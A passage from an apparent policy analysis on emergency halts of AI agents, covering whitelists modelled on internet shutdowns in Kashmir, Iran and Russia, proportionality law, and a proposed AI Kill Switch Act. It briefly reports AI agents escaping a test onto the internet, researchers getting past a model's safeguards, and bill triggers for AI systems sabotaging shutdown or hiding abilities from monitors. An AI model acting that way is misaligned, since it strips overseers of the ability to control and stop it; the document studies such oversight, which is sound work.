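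Human approval keeps the most functions available, but it needs a lot of staff. Reid and colleagues note that the program around a model can include approval checkpoints, and warn that human oversight may become overloaded. The filter in the example flags 10,445 agents. If each makes five requests an hour and a person needs a minute to check each request, the operator needs about 870 people working without a break. Checking requests from all one million agents would take more than 83,000 people.

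Partial measures also make an imperfect filter easier to tolerate. An operator could cap the spending of all 10,445 flagged agents, then run a second check and stop only the agents that fail both. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it would stop 405 runaways and only about 100 bystanders. The other 45 flagged runaways would keep running under the cap while staff investigated them. The two checks would have to use different evidence, such as payment records and message patterns, because otherwise they would tend to flag the same bystanders.

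Partial restrictions don't help much if one action could be catastrophic. An agent limited to one command a minute can still shut down a power station in the first minute. If an agent has that kind of access, the operator should revoke it as soon as there is serious suspicion and investigate afterwards.

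## Exempting essential services

An authority that needs a broad halt can still try to keep hospitals, banks and transport running. The usual tool is a whitelist of services that stay reachable while the authority blocks everything else. Governments in Kashmir, Iran and Russia have used whitelists to soften internet shutdowns, but in each place some permitted services still didn't work.

### Kashmir's 301 websites

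In January 2020, five months after Kashmir lost internet access, India's Supreme Court told the government to review the shutdown and restore essential services. The regional government published a list of 153 permitted websites, which it soon extended to 301. Its Home Department ordered internet providers to install firewalls that allowed only the listed sites, according to The Wire.

Lakshané and Waghre (2020), in *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, tested the sites under the same restrictions. Only 126 of the 301 entries were usable to any degree, and only 58 of those worked without losing important features. The main cause was that the list usually gave only a site's main address, while a typical web page makes about 70 requests, many of them to other addresses that supply images, layout or search functions. Amazon's Indian shop barely worked, while the local Public Works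 Department's site loaded normally because all of it came from one address.

Logins failed for the same reason. ICICI Bank's home page was on the list, but its customers log in at a different address, which wasn't. Customers could reach the login page for only two of the 15 banking sites. None of the four webmail services worked. An official who checked the list by opening each home page would have missed many of these problems.

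The choice of sites was also odd. The list included Google's Canadian and British search pages but not its Indian one, and Amazon and Flipkart but not their rivals Snapdeal and eBay. It had categories for cars and entertainment but none for health, although some health sites may have come under "services" or the general entry for government addresses. Eight entries gave a name but no address, so internet providers had to guess what they covered. The providers were responsible for keeping unlisted sites blocked, which gave them a reason to interpret those entries narrowly.

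### Iran's domestic network

Iran has spent almost twenty years building a domestic intranet, the National Information Network, which can keep Iranian sites and apps running when the government cuts international connections. Banking and local apps had worked during earlier blackouts, according to Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026). But on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, the Supreme National Security Council ordered a blackout that disabled the intranet too.

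Domestic services such as banking portals and the ride-hailing app Snapp began to return on 17 January, and Google Search followed a day later. Filterwatch (2026), which monitors Iran's internet controls, attributes the restoration partly to economic losses of about 5 trillion tomans a day. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that Iran could restore services selectively because it had mostly filtered traffic at the edge of its network instead of withdrawing the routes.

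When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the government cut international access again but left the intranet on. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes a list, published by domestic news agencies, of permitted sites for maps, messaging, translation, video and government services. The government also exempted officials and other trusted users, who had "white SIM cards" with open internet access. Businesses could apply for a paid version, which was at first limited to 500 users. According to ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist* (2026), the government can sort users this way because databases link SIM cards and devices to national identity numbers.

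The intranet was much less reliable after the first two weeks. Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) reports that two large banks' online systems were down for more than a week from 9 March. Official media blamed hardware changes, while another outlet suggested that one bank had switched off its servers to avoid a cyberattack, so the blackout may not have been the cause. Two domestic messaging apps also failed, and a third told users it would delete large files because it was short of storage. People who had lost access to foreign apps had probably added to the load. A user told Iran International that by May, uploading one picture to the messaging app Rubika could take an hour.

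Some domestic sites also depend on foreign services but keep working for a while after losing access to them. A website needs a security certificate, which expires unless the owner renews it. *Letsencrypt blocked in Iran*, by the Iranian site operator mimahoda, describes certificates expiring because the server could no longer renew them with a foreign issuer. A site with this problem could pass every test on the first day of a halt and fail weeks later.

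### Russia's permitted apps

Russia has regularly cut mobile internet since May 2025, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones that navigate by phone masts. By December there were about 2,000 cuts a month, according to Carnegie Politika (2025). The Digital Development Ministry agreed with telecoms operators on a whitelist of services that stay available during the cuts, and the operators enforce it. The first published version included government services, online marketplaces, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger Max, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). Gazprombank was the only bank on it, according to www1.ru (2025).

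The ministry later added supermarket chains, a volunteer platform and the channel of a prominent propagandist (Meduza, *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’*, 2026). Being on the list didn't guarantee that a service worked. Yandex's services were on it from the start, yet people in Rostov-on-Don found that the company's browser worked only partly, according to local reports cited by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. When central Moscow lost mobile internet in March 2026, couriers stopped working and card terminals failed (Zair-Bek, *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, 2026). Almost nine months after the first list, President Putin ordered officials to keep health platforms, government services and electronic payments available during the cuts, according to The Moscow Times (2026), which suggests that the list had not done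 so.

### Less harm per day, but more days

Even a poor exemption can do a lot of good. Access to one insurance website would have spared Kashmir's dialysis patients weeks of charges. In Iran, the ride-hailing company Snapp reported in January that ride requests had fallen by 80%, although its app was reachable on the country's intranet (The National, 2026). The unrest probably kept many people at home, but the remaining requests could still have included trips to hospital.

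Exemptions can make a shutdown easier to prolong. ASL19 argues that Iran's paid access for businesses did this by letting the government avoid paralysing the economy. The people most able to object also had a reason to ask for an exemption instead of an end to the blackout. *The Digital Frontline* (Filterwatch, 2026) reports that a representative of the computer trade publicly requested separate access for online businesses within days. Under pressure, the government later extended special SIM cards to some professions (Associated Press, *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions*, 2026), while many people who earned their living on Instagram or YouTube lost their income.

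The lengths of Iran's blackouts fit this argument only loosely. Domestic services were off for about nine days in January, while the blackout that spared them lasted about 88 days, according to New Lines Magazine (2026). But the longer blackout coincided with a war and ended as a truce approached. In 2019, Iran also left its intranet available, but it restored the internet after about a week. Russia is a clearer example. By July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the region around Moscow were unrestricted, and the whitelist had become part of everyday life (Aris, 2026, *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*).

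Suppose a halt costs $10 million a day and would last ten days without exemptions. If exempting essential services halves the daily cost but the halt then lasts thirty days, the total rises from $100 million to $150 million, and anyone without an exemption suffers three times as long. An authority that exempts hospitals and banks therefore needs to track the halt's cost to everyone else, because the institutions that complained loudest will have stopped complaining.

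### A hospital's supply agent

Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to pause "non-essential" agents would need a whitelist too. A hospital's agent that orders dialysis filters, for example, would keep working only if the whitelist covered both the agent and the services it depends on.

| What the agent needs | What the exemption might miss |
|---|---|
| A model | A software company holds the account, so the model provider has no record of the hospital |
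| A cloud machine | The machine stays on, but its sign-in service stops |
| Stock records | They are in another company's cloud |
| The supplier | Its own agent checks the warehouse using a different model |
| Payment | The bank is exempt, but the service that checks for fraud isn't |
| Delivery | The courier's booking agent counts as non-essential |
| Security certificates | They expire during a long halt |
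| Monitoring and an off switch | Staff can't see what the agent is doing or stop it |

If the authority has a 95% chance of getting each of these eight right, and the mistakes are unrelated, the agent has a 66% chance of working. Raising that to 95% would require the authority to get each one right 99.4% of the time. A practice run that blocks everything except the proposed exemptions would find most of the gaps, if it continues through to a completed test order.

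The exemption can also extend to businesses that aren't essential. The supplier's agent may serve forty hospitals and two thousand beauty salons, and the courier delivers for everyone. If the authority exempts both companies completely, the pause won't apply to much of the ordinary economy. It can limit the exemption to hospital work only if the companies can separate that work from the rest.

Some hospitals may not need an exemption for a short halt. A hospital with a week's stock of filters and a buyer who can phone the supplier could manage without its AI agent for a few days. Iran's Health Ministry prepared for a similar problem on the third day of the war by announcing that treatment would continue even if electronic prescriptions failed. The authority does not need to exempt services that can run by hand for the length of the halt.

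### Organisations, functions or transactions

Exempting whole organisations is the quickest method, because a model provider can leave named accounts switched on. Anthropic did this when it restored Mythos to a list of organisations in June 2026. But exempting a hospital would also exempt its marketing chatbot, and the list could miss a small clinic that gets its agent through a software company's shared account. Large organisations are also more likely to know whom to ask for an exemption.

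A register of exempt organisations may also outlast the emergency. After Iran partly restored the internet, data centres had to check their customers' identities to get stable connections (Filterwatch, *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers*, 2026). By November, parliament was considering a bill to make online services verify their users (Abedi, *Iran's internet bill targets anonymity by tying accounts to real identities*, 2026).

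Exempting a function, such as ordering medical supplies, treats a clinic and a large hospital alike. Russia planned to do this for cash machines by keeping machine-to-machine connections running (Meduza's *Russia prepares 'white list' of essential services to keep online*, 2025). But a cash machine has a narrow job, while one purchasing agent may buy both medical supplies and office chairs, so the operator would have to restrict what the agent can do during the halt, for instance by letting it contact only medical suppliers. Russia's plan also required phone users to pass a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, before they could open a permitted service (www1.ru's *A "White List" of Digital Services*, 2025), which an exemption for agents couldn't use.

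Exempting individual transactions is the most precise method. The hospital could register its suppliers, products and usual quantities in advance, and the payment network would accept an order for filters from a registered supplier up to, say, $5,000 a week. Unusual but genuine orders would need a person's approval, and there might be many of them in an emergency. The model provider can't apply this method, because the agent has to use the model before there is an order to check.

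A combination of limits would probably work best. The model provider could exempt the hospital's supply account, the hospital could switch off the agent's other functions, and the payment network could check each order. A fault would then do serious damage only if several limits failed to stop it.

### Runaway agents on the list

An exempt agent can be a runaway. In the earlier example, 500 of a million agents were runaways and each one left running did $20,000 of damage, an average of $10 across all million agents. If exempt agents are no more likely than others to be runaways, an exemption is worth giving whenever stopping the agent would cost more than $10. Stopping an agent that orders dialysis filters would cost well over $10.

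But if the fault came from an update to purchasing software that many hospitals use, and 10% of the exempt agents are runaways, the expected damage rises to $2,000 per agent and far fewer exemptions are worth giving. Before using a whitelist drawn up before the incident, the authority should check whether the agents on it share a model, a supplier or a recent update with the runaways.

Agents could also get onto the list under false pretences or change after approval. Meduza (2026) cites a source who described sites in Russia that registered as online shops and later offered VPNs. The ministry asked hosting companies to move approved services into separate blocks of addresses, so that unapproved sites couldn't share their exemption. The equivalent for agents would be to give each exempt agent its own account and login. This would stop other agents from using the exemption, but to detect an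 approved agent doing something else, the operator would have to compare its activity with its approved job throughout the halt.

Attackers have more reason to take over software that stays on when other software is shut down. Soon after the February attacks on Iran began, someone hacked Bade Saba, a prayer-times app with more than 30 million installs, and used its notifications to urge soldiers to surrender. During a pause on AI agents, a stolen login for a hospital's exempt agent would be similarly valuable.

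The authority therefore has to be able to cancel one exemption without cancelling the others. Iran reportedly did this in March 2026, when it restricted the white SIM cards that Oil Ministry staff used for oil transactions. A hospital that lost its exemption this way would need someone who could order the filters by phone that day.

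## Testing whether a halt is necessary and proportionate

Exemptions reduce the harm of a halt, but the authority still has to show that the halt was needed. Courts in many countries judge this by proportionality, the legal requirement that a measure do no more harm than its aim justifies. They ask whether the law allows the measure, whether its aim is legitimate, whether it can achieve that aim, whether something less harmful would work, and whether the harm is in proportion to the benefit. According to the UN human rights office's *Internet shutdowns* (2022), the government has to prove that a shutdown passes all of these tests.

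The rights at stake in a halt on AI agents would be those of their owners and customers, and they include more than free speech. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about the shutdown in Kashmir, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the constitution also protects trade over the internet.

### A law that allows it

Togo cut off the internet in September 2017, during protests over presidential term limits. It later argued that the protests could have turned into a civil war. In *Amnesty International Togo and Others v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court, West Africa's regional court, accepted that this kind of argument "has merit". But Togo couldn't point to any law that allowed the shutdown, so it lost at the first step of the test, and the judges never weighed the danger against the shutdown's harm.

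The UN office argues that a law referring only to public order or national security, without setting out when a shutdown is allowed, is probably too imprecise to be a legal basis for one.

The law also has to protect bystanders. In December 2012, Russia's drug control agency ordered a block on a website of folk tales about cannabis. The block covered the site's IP address, which a hosting company had also assigned to Vladimir Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing. His site stayed blocked until March 2013. Russian courts found that the telecoms regulator had followed the law, and the Constitutional Court told site owners in this position to raise the matter with their hosting company.

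In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that the law itself was the problem. The law didn't require the regulator to check who else used an address, although a common lookup tool would have listed the sites. Nor did it require the regulator to assess the side effects, warn the owners or get a court's approval. An organisation that intervened in the case calculated that 97% of the 6.5 million internet resources blocked in Russia by June 2017 were not the intended targets. As in Togo's case, the government lost on the law alone, and the court didn't consider whether the block was necessary.

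A power to suspend accounts at a model provider could have the same defect. A law modelled on Russia's would let a regulator suspend an account shared by thousands of businesses without asking who they were.

### An aim, and evidence that the measure can achieve it

Courts rarely reject a government's aim, since public safety and national security both qualify. A more common problem is that the government states no aim. Of the 931 shutdowns that campaigners recorded between 2016 and 2021, 228 had no known official justification, according to the UN office. The aim also has to be specific enough for a judge to check, such as reducing fraudulent payments rather than "restoring confidence in AI".

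Governments often say that shutdowns prevent violence. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, tested this statistically in India, which had carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns. Shutdowns were associated with increases in violent protest much more than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march takes much more coordination than a riot, so people who lose their connection switch from marching to rioting. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted organised peaceful protest, but this effect was "highly inconsistent".

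Officials tend to cut the internet when they expect the worst unrest, so violence would be higher during shutdowns even if the shutdowns had no effect on it. The UN office overlooks this when it treats the spikes in violence that followed many shutdowns as a sign that shutdowns often fail.

*Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary paper, uses a better comparison. When an Indian district loses its mobile internet, some parts of it may still get a signal from long-range masts in the next district. Schiller compared these places with neighbouring ones that were cut off. Both were under the same order, usually because of the same protests, so a difference in rioting is more likely to come from the lost connection. Schiller found that shutdowns increase riots.

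The sample is fairly small, with 128 subdistricts that lost their connection and 102 that kept it, and it leaves out Jammu and Kashmir. It also covers only shutdowns with some unrest nearby in the week before or after, so it excludes any precautionary shutdown that kept an area completely calm.

An analysis on an Oxford Internet Institute website seems to find the opposite, but it doesn't show that shutdowns calm riots. In India, the number of riots fell by 0.08 with each further day of a shutdown, while protests showed no clear change. That is a drop of less than one riot over ten days. The analysis also compares later days of a shutdown with earlier ones, and riots usually die down anyway.

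Some governments also cut the internet to stop cheating in school exams. The UN office counts 38 such cases from 2016 to 2021, almost all of them nationwide. The Internet Society, which campaigns against shutdowns, cites research finding that these shutdowns don't prevent cheating. Overall, the evidence is too weak to prove that shutdowns usually backfire, but it also offers little support to a government that has to prove they work.

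These findings are less informative about AI agents. An internet shutdown affects violence only indirectly, by making it harder for people to organise, whereas refusing a fraudulent payment prevents the harm directly, unless the agent finds another way to pay.

### A less harmful alternative

In the *Bhasin* case, the government said it didn't have the technology to block only some internet services. The Supreme Court replied that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time. The government should at least have tried to find out whether blocking only social media was feasible. An authority that had never asked payment companies whether they could stop one group of agents would be in a similarly weak position.

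It is harder to decide how well the alternative has to work. The Supreme Court compared the German and Canadian approaches. German courts reject a measure at this step only if something milder would be equally effective. Canadian courts, as the Supreme Court reads them, don't require the alternative to be equally effective, but they do require the measure to have a more important aim to begin with.

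The difference matters because a targeted halt will almost always miss something. The filter in the earlier example missed 50 runaway agents, but a blanket halt would have stopped nearly a million more bystanders. Under the German approach, the blanket halt would pass this step because the filter missed those 50 runaways, and the outcome would depend on the final weighing of harm against benefit. If judges instead required the mildest measure available, almost any halt would fail, since somebody can usually suggest a slightly milder one that works slightly less well.

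The Supreme Court favoured a middle course proposed by the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Under this approach, the authority lists the feasible alternatives and keeps those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". It then compares how much each achieves with how much it restricts people's rights. For the filter, the authority would ask whether catching the last 50 runaways is worth stopping all those extra bystanders.

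The UN office takes a stricter view of internet shutdowns than the Supreme Court, which would allow a complete shutdown if it were "necessary" and "unavoidable". The UN office says that a blanket shutdown can never be justified, and that even one limited to a single service is acceptable only as a last resort. Vodafone, a telecoms company that has to carry out shutdown orders, agreed with the UN office on blanket shutdowns in September 2026. A halt on agents' payments is probably closer to the single-service case, because people could still communicate and pay for things themselves.

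### Publication, deadlines and review

Under India's 2017 rules, normally only a senior home affairs official can order a shutdown. In an emergency a less senior official can do so, but the order lapses unless the senior official confirms it within 24 hours. Every order must give reasons, and a committee must review it within five working days.

The Supreme Court added three requirements. Governments must publish every order, because people can't challenge an order they haven't seen. The committee must review each order again every seven working days. No order may be indefinite, although the court didn't set a maximum length. The US government never published its June 2026 order against Anthropic, as Perez notes, so that order would have failed the first requirement.

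The weakest safeguard is the committee, which consists entirely of senior officials from the government that ordered the shutdown. The UN office instead wants a court or another independent body to approve each shutdown beforehand.

India has mostly not complied. The ruling didn't restore anyone's connection, and *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, 2020) criticises it for giving the region's people no immediate relief. The government hadn't shown the judges all of its orders, so they didn't decide whether each one was lawful and told the government to review them. Six days later, people in some Jammu districts could open bank and government websites on their phones, but people in Kashmir still couldn't, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020). The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in May because the government was still limiting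 mobile internet to 2G speeds.

Other parts of India did little better. Maheshwari and Daka report in *Curtains over Connectivity* (2024) that India had 428 recorded shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and that most of the state governments responsible still didn't publish their orders. According to Human Rights Watch, all of Punjab lost mobile internet for three days in March 2023 while police looked for one separatist leader. In 2026, Tech Policy Press described mobile internet suspensions around protest sites in Delhi as routine.

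Court rulings can also come too late to change much. The ruling against Togo came almost three years after the shutdown. The court awarded each of the eight applicants 2 million CFA francs, or about $3,400. Together, the awards came to roughly 1.5% of what the applicants said the shutdown had cost the economy. Senegal shut down the internet in June and July 2023, and the ECOWAS Court (2025) ruled against it nearly two years later. The UN office notes that some judges refuse to decide a case once the shutdown has ended.

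### A blanket moratorium on drilling

A court can act faster. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. In late May, the US Interior Department banned new drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On 22 June, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the ban, which he called a "blanket moratorium".

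American judges usually review this kind of order by asking whether the agency acted arbitrarily, rather than by applying the proportionality test. The answer depends largely on whether the agency's evidence supports its decision. The judge found that the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous because one had failed, which he compared to treating all aeroplanes as dangerous because one was. He also found that the department hadn't explained why its evidence justified a limit of 500 feet.

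The department withdrew the ban and issued a second one on 12 July. It defined the banned drilling by equipment type instead of water depth, but covered largely the same rigs. The department also gave fuller reasons. One was that the spill was already using much of the equipment and staff available to deal with a blowout, so another blowout could be much worse. This was a better argument for a broad ban because it applied even to a well-run rig.

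The department lifted the second ban in October, several weeks early. The judge later held the department in contempt for its response to his ruling, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012 because he hadn't forbidden a new ban. The lawsuit improved the government's reasons much more than it changed what the rigs could do.

The objection to treating every rig alike would be weaker for AI agents that share a model, because a fault in the model could affect all of them, while rigs may have different crews and equipment. The authority would still need some evidence that the fault was in the model and not in one company's software.

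### When proof would take too long

The strongest objection to these requirements is that harm may spread while the authority gathers evidence. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Other passengers could have pressed the stop button without knowing why he had fallen, but they passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

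When Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion, it didn't know who was behind it. In the earlier example of a fault that doubles every ten minutes, an authority that waited an hour for proof would face 32,000 runaways instead of 500.

But stopping an escalator does little harm, and Hugging Face was defending its own systems. A national halt would affect millions of people who had done nothing wrong, so it should require more evidence. India's emergency rule suggests a compromise in which the authority may act first on limited evidence, but the order ends automatically unless somebody more senior finds good reasons to continue it. Starting a halt can then require weaker evidence than continuing it.

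The authority could keep issuing short orders. The Supreme Court has called repeated orders under a related public-order power an abuse. An extension should therefore require new evidence, not just a copy of the first order.

### A 12-hour stop on agents' payments

Suppose that at 9 am, a payments regulator learns that AI agents are sending money to fraudsters. The losses are running at $1 million an hour, and nobody knows which agents are at fault. The regulator drafts an order telling every bank and card network in the country to refuse payments from AI agents until 9 pm, when it expects engineers to have fixed the fault. (All the figures here are invented.)

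The regulator first needs a published law that lets it suspend a whole class of payments. A general duty to protect the financial system might be too vague. After *Kharitonov*, a European regulator would also want the law to require a check on who else the order would affect. Preventing theft is clearly a legitimate aim.

It is less clear whether the order can achieve this, because banks can't always recognise agents' payments. If 60% of the fraudulent payments were labelled as an agent's, the order would prevent at most $7.2 million of the $12 million that agents would otherwise lose, and less if agents switched to unlabelled payments.

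To estimate the cost, suppose the country's agents do work that depends on labelled payments and is worth $2 million an hour. Of that work, 30% can't wait 12 hours, and 80% of that urgent work can't be done another way. If restarting costs $1 million, the earlier loss formula gives a total of about $6.8 million.

If most of the fraudsters are payees that the agents' owners have never paid before, the regulator could instead have banks refuse only agents' payments to new payees. Suppose this narrower order would stop 90% of the fraud that the full order would stop and do a tenth of the harm.

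| Measure, for 12 hours | Fraud prevented | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all agents' payments | $7.2m | $6.8m |
| Refuse agents' payments to new payees | $6.5m | $0.7m |

The full order would prevent $0.7 million more fraud than the narrower measure, at an extra cost of $6.1 million. A regulator that considered only the full order would miss this, because the order would seem just about worthwhile on its own. Under the German approach, the full order would pass the test for alternatives, because the narrower measure is slightly less effective, but it would probably fail the final weighing. Bilchitz's approach would reject it earlier, as soon as the regulator compared the two measures.

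A different fault could justify the full order for a while. Suppose the agents are making thousands of unwanted purchases from their usual suppliers, with the same losses. Blocking new payees wouldn't help, and at 9 am the regulator might have no other option. At noon, engineers trace the fault to one company's software, which 5% of the agents use, and the company can switch those agents off.

A full stop from 9 am to noon would prevent about $1.8 million of losses. It would cost about $1.5 million if only 10% of the agents' work couldn't wait three hours, so it would narrowly pass the test. After noon, a full stop would be hard to defend, because switching off only the faulty agents would stop more of the damage, including payments without a label, and leave the other 95% running. The regulator should have ordered a stop of about three hours instead of 12, with the option to extend it before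 it expired so that nobody would have to restart twice.

The regulator has to weigh more than money. If agents handle payroll for 20,000 people who are due wages that evening, even an order that costs little could leave some of them without food or rent money. The regulator would have to exempt those payments or make sure staff could send them by hand.

Under India's deadlines, a 12-hour order would expire before anyone had to confirm it, so a second official would need to review this one within an hour or so. The regulator would also have to publish the order when it took effect, with its reasons, its end time and a number to call about urgent payments. No court could hear a full challenge by 9 pm, so people who lost money would need a way to get a ruling, and perhaps compensation, afterwards. The regulator should write down at 9 am what it knows and which alternatives it has rejected, so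 that its decision can be judged later.

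## Deciding who may order a halt

A payments regulator that discovers a fraud can halt the AI agents involved at once only if the law has already given that power to the regulator, rather than to a minister, a judge or the companies that run the agents. Hardly any country has settled who may order such a halt. Perez argues that a legal system for stopping any technology has to answer four questions: where the technology can physically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence.

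In the June 2026 dispute over Fable, Anthropic clearly could switch the model off, but it disagreed with the government about who should decide, whether the evidence was good enough and whose judgement of the model's safety should prevail.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Internet shutdowns are mostly examples of stopping too much. Perez looked for failures to stop AI systems in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms involving AI, which had 1,480 entries in May 2026. After setting aside 80 entries used to develop the method and another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez had 1,213 incidents left. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

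Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first reading. Both received the same instructions and news reports, and neither saw the other's answers. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether a stop would have been possible. Where they disagreed, Perez either decided the case or applied rules, fixed in advance, that resolved remaining doubts against the paper's argument.

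In 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but two coders who each answered "nothing" at random four times in five would agree about 65% of the time. The models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been possible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mainly for their difficulty, and overruled the models in five. Still, the main figure looks fairly solid, since 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

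The meaning of that figure is less clear. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. A faster decision by an official wouldn't have helped the child. The database also misses many successful stops, since people are less likely to report prevented harms.

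In 340 incidents, 28% of the total, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. This share is a better measure of stopping too little, although the true figure may be lower because Perez included doubtful cases in this group.

In the other 632 incidents without a stop, Perez found that one was possible but that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The legal share depends partly on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For agents, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases, but most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The data are therefore only weak evidence that a new legal power over purchasing agents would achieve little unless somebody also built the means to use it.

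### Five possible decision-makers

The 241 incidents that did end in a stop show who has acted so far. Perez's categories don't separate regulators from ministers.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Best information | Likely bias | Accountable to | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or other company | Minutes | Its own systems and accounts | Keeping customers online | Customers and shareholders | 76, plus 34 by platforms and cloud companies |
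| Sector regulator | Days | Harm in its own sector | Defending its earlier approvals | Courts and the legislature | 58, including ministers |
| Minister | Hours to days | Intelligence reports and several sectors | Avoiding blame | Parliament and voters | Included above |
| Court | Days to years | Evidence from both sides | Waiting for proof | Higher courts | 41 |
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what it measures | Its designers' mistakes | Whoever set the threshold | 32 |

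Some of those who might order a halt would be too slow in the worst cases. The fault described earlier, which doubled every ten minutes, would reach all one million agents in under two hours. In June 2026, the US government took about a day after Amazon's warning to issue a formal order against Anthropic.

A provider can act much sooner, but loses revenue by doing so. Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting one that customers are already using. The provider also may not always be better informed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments while being capable of hiding evidence.

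Regulators can halt something important before they know the cause of a problem. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th, the European regulator on the 12th and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the 13th. The FAA may have been slower because a grounding cast doubt on its own certification of the aircraft, or because it wanted more evidence. A regulator for AI agents would have a further problem, because hospitals, shops and banks may use the same purchasing software but answer to different regulators.

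A minister can act across all those sectors. But voters would blame a minister for failing to prevent a dramatic disaster, while the costs of an unnecessary halt would be spread over thousands of businesses. Ministers therefore have a reason to stop too much when the danger is visible, and much less reason to act on small harms that nobody has added up. This may partly explain why so many of Perez's incidents continued.

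Courts are better at reviewing a halt than ordering one. They hear both sides, but somebody has to bring a case and gather the evidence. One American dispute, over whether LinkedIn could block a company's data-collecting software, lasted more than five years.

An automatic rule is fast enough for almost anything, but its false alarms add up. Suppose software checks every minute whether agents are behaving abnormally, and wrongly triggers a halt once in 100,000 checks. That would cause about five false halts a year, costing about $8 million at the earlier estimate of $1.6 million for halting one provider for two hours. Some researchers propose a different automatic rule, in which AI chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. This would protect against officials who are slow to act, but a fault in the renewal system would cause a blanket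 halt.

### The American kill-switch bill

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most developed proposal for letting a minister decide whether to order a halt. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running.

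In the sponsors' draft of 13 July, the bill applies to companies that run an AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The bill would cover the large model providers and might cover a cloud company that resells their models. It would not cover a bank that runs agents only for itself, or a start-up with a dangerous model but few customers.

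Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but only after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
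- Unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- The system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

These triggers require very different amounts of harm. Agents losing $1 million an hour to fraudsters would take more than four days to reach the damage threshold. But the loss-of-control trigger has no minimum harm, so a shop's agent that pursued the wrong goal could in theory meet it after a single purchase.

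The draft also requires an incident to have happened already, though some supporters describe it differently. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). In the draft, a credible risk matters only for the capabilities that the department may require companies to build.

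The announcement presents the bill as a response to both the Fable case and the escape of OpenAI's agents, but the bill might not have covered either. Getting past a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did, is not one of the four kinds of incident in the bill's definition. The definition also excludes structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, though the government could argue that the test had ended once the agents reached the open internet.

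The bill deals with collateral damage mainly in advance, through the department's rules on shutdown capability. When the department writes those rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. These duties don't extend to emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm an order would do to bystanders.

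The company would have to tell users about the order, and how it might affect them, as soon as practicable, so the notice could arrive after the model had stopped. It might also reach only the software company that holds the account, not the hospital that uses its agents.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and failure to reply would count as a refusal. If the company used the full 48 hours, it could be offline for a week before it knew the result. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill gives the company's customers no right of appeal, although they might bear most of the losses.

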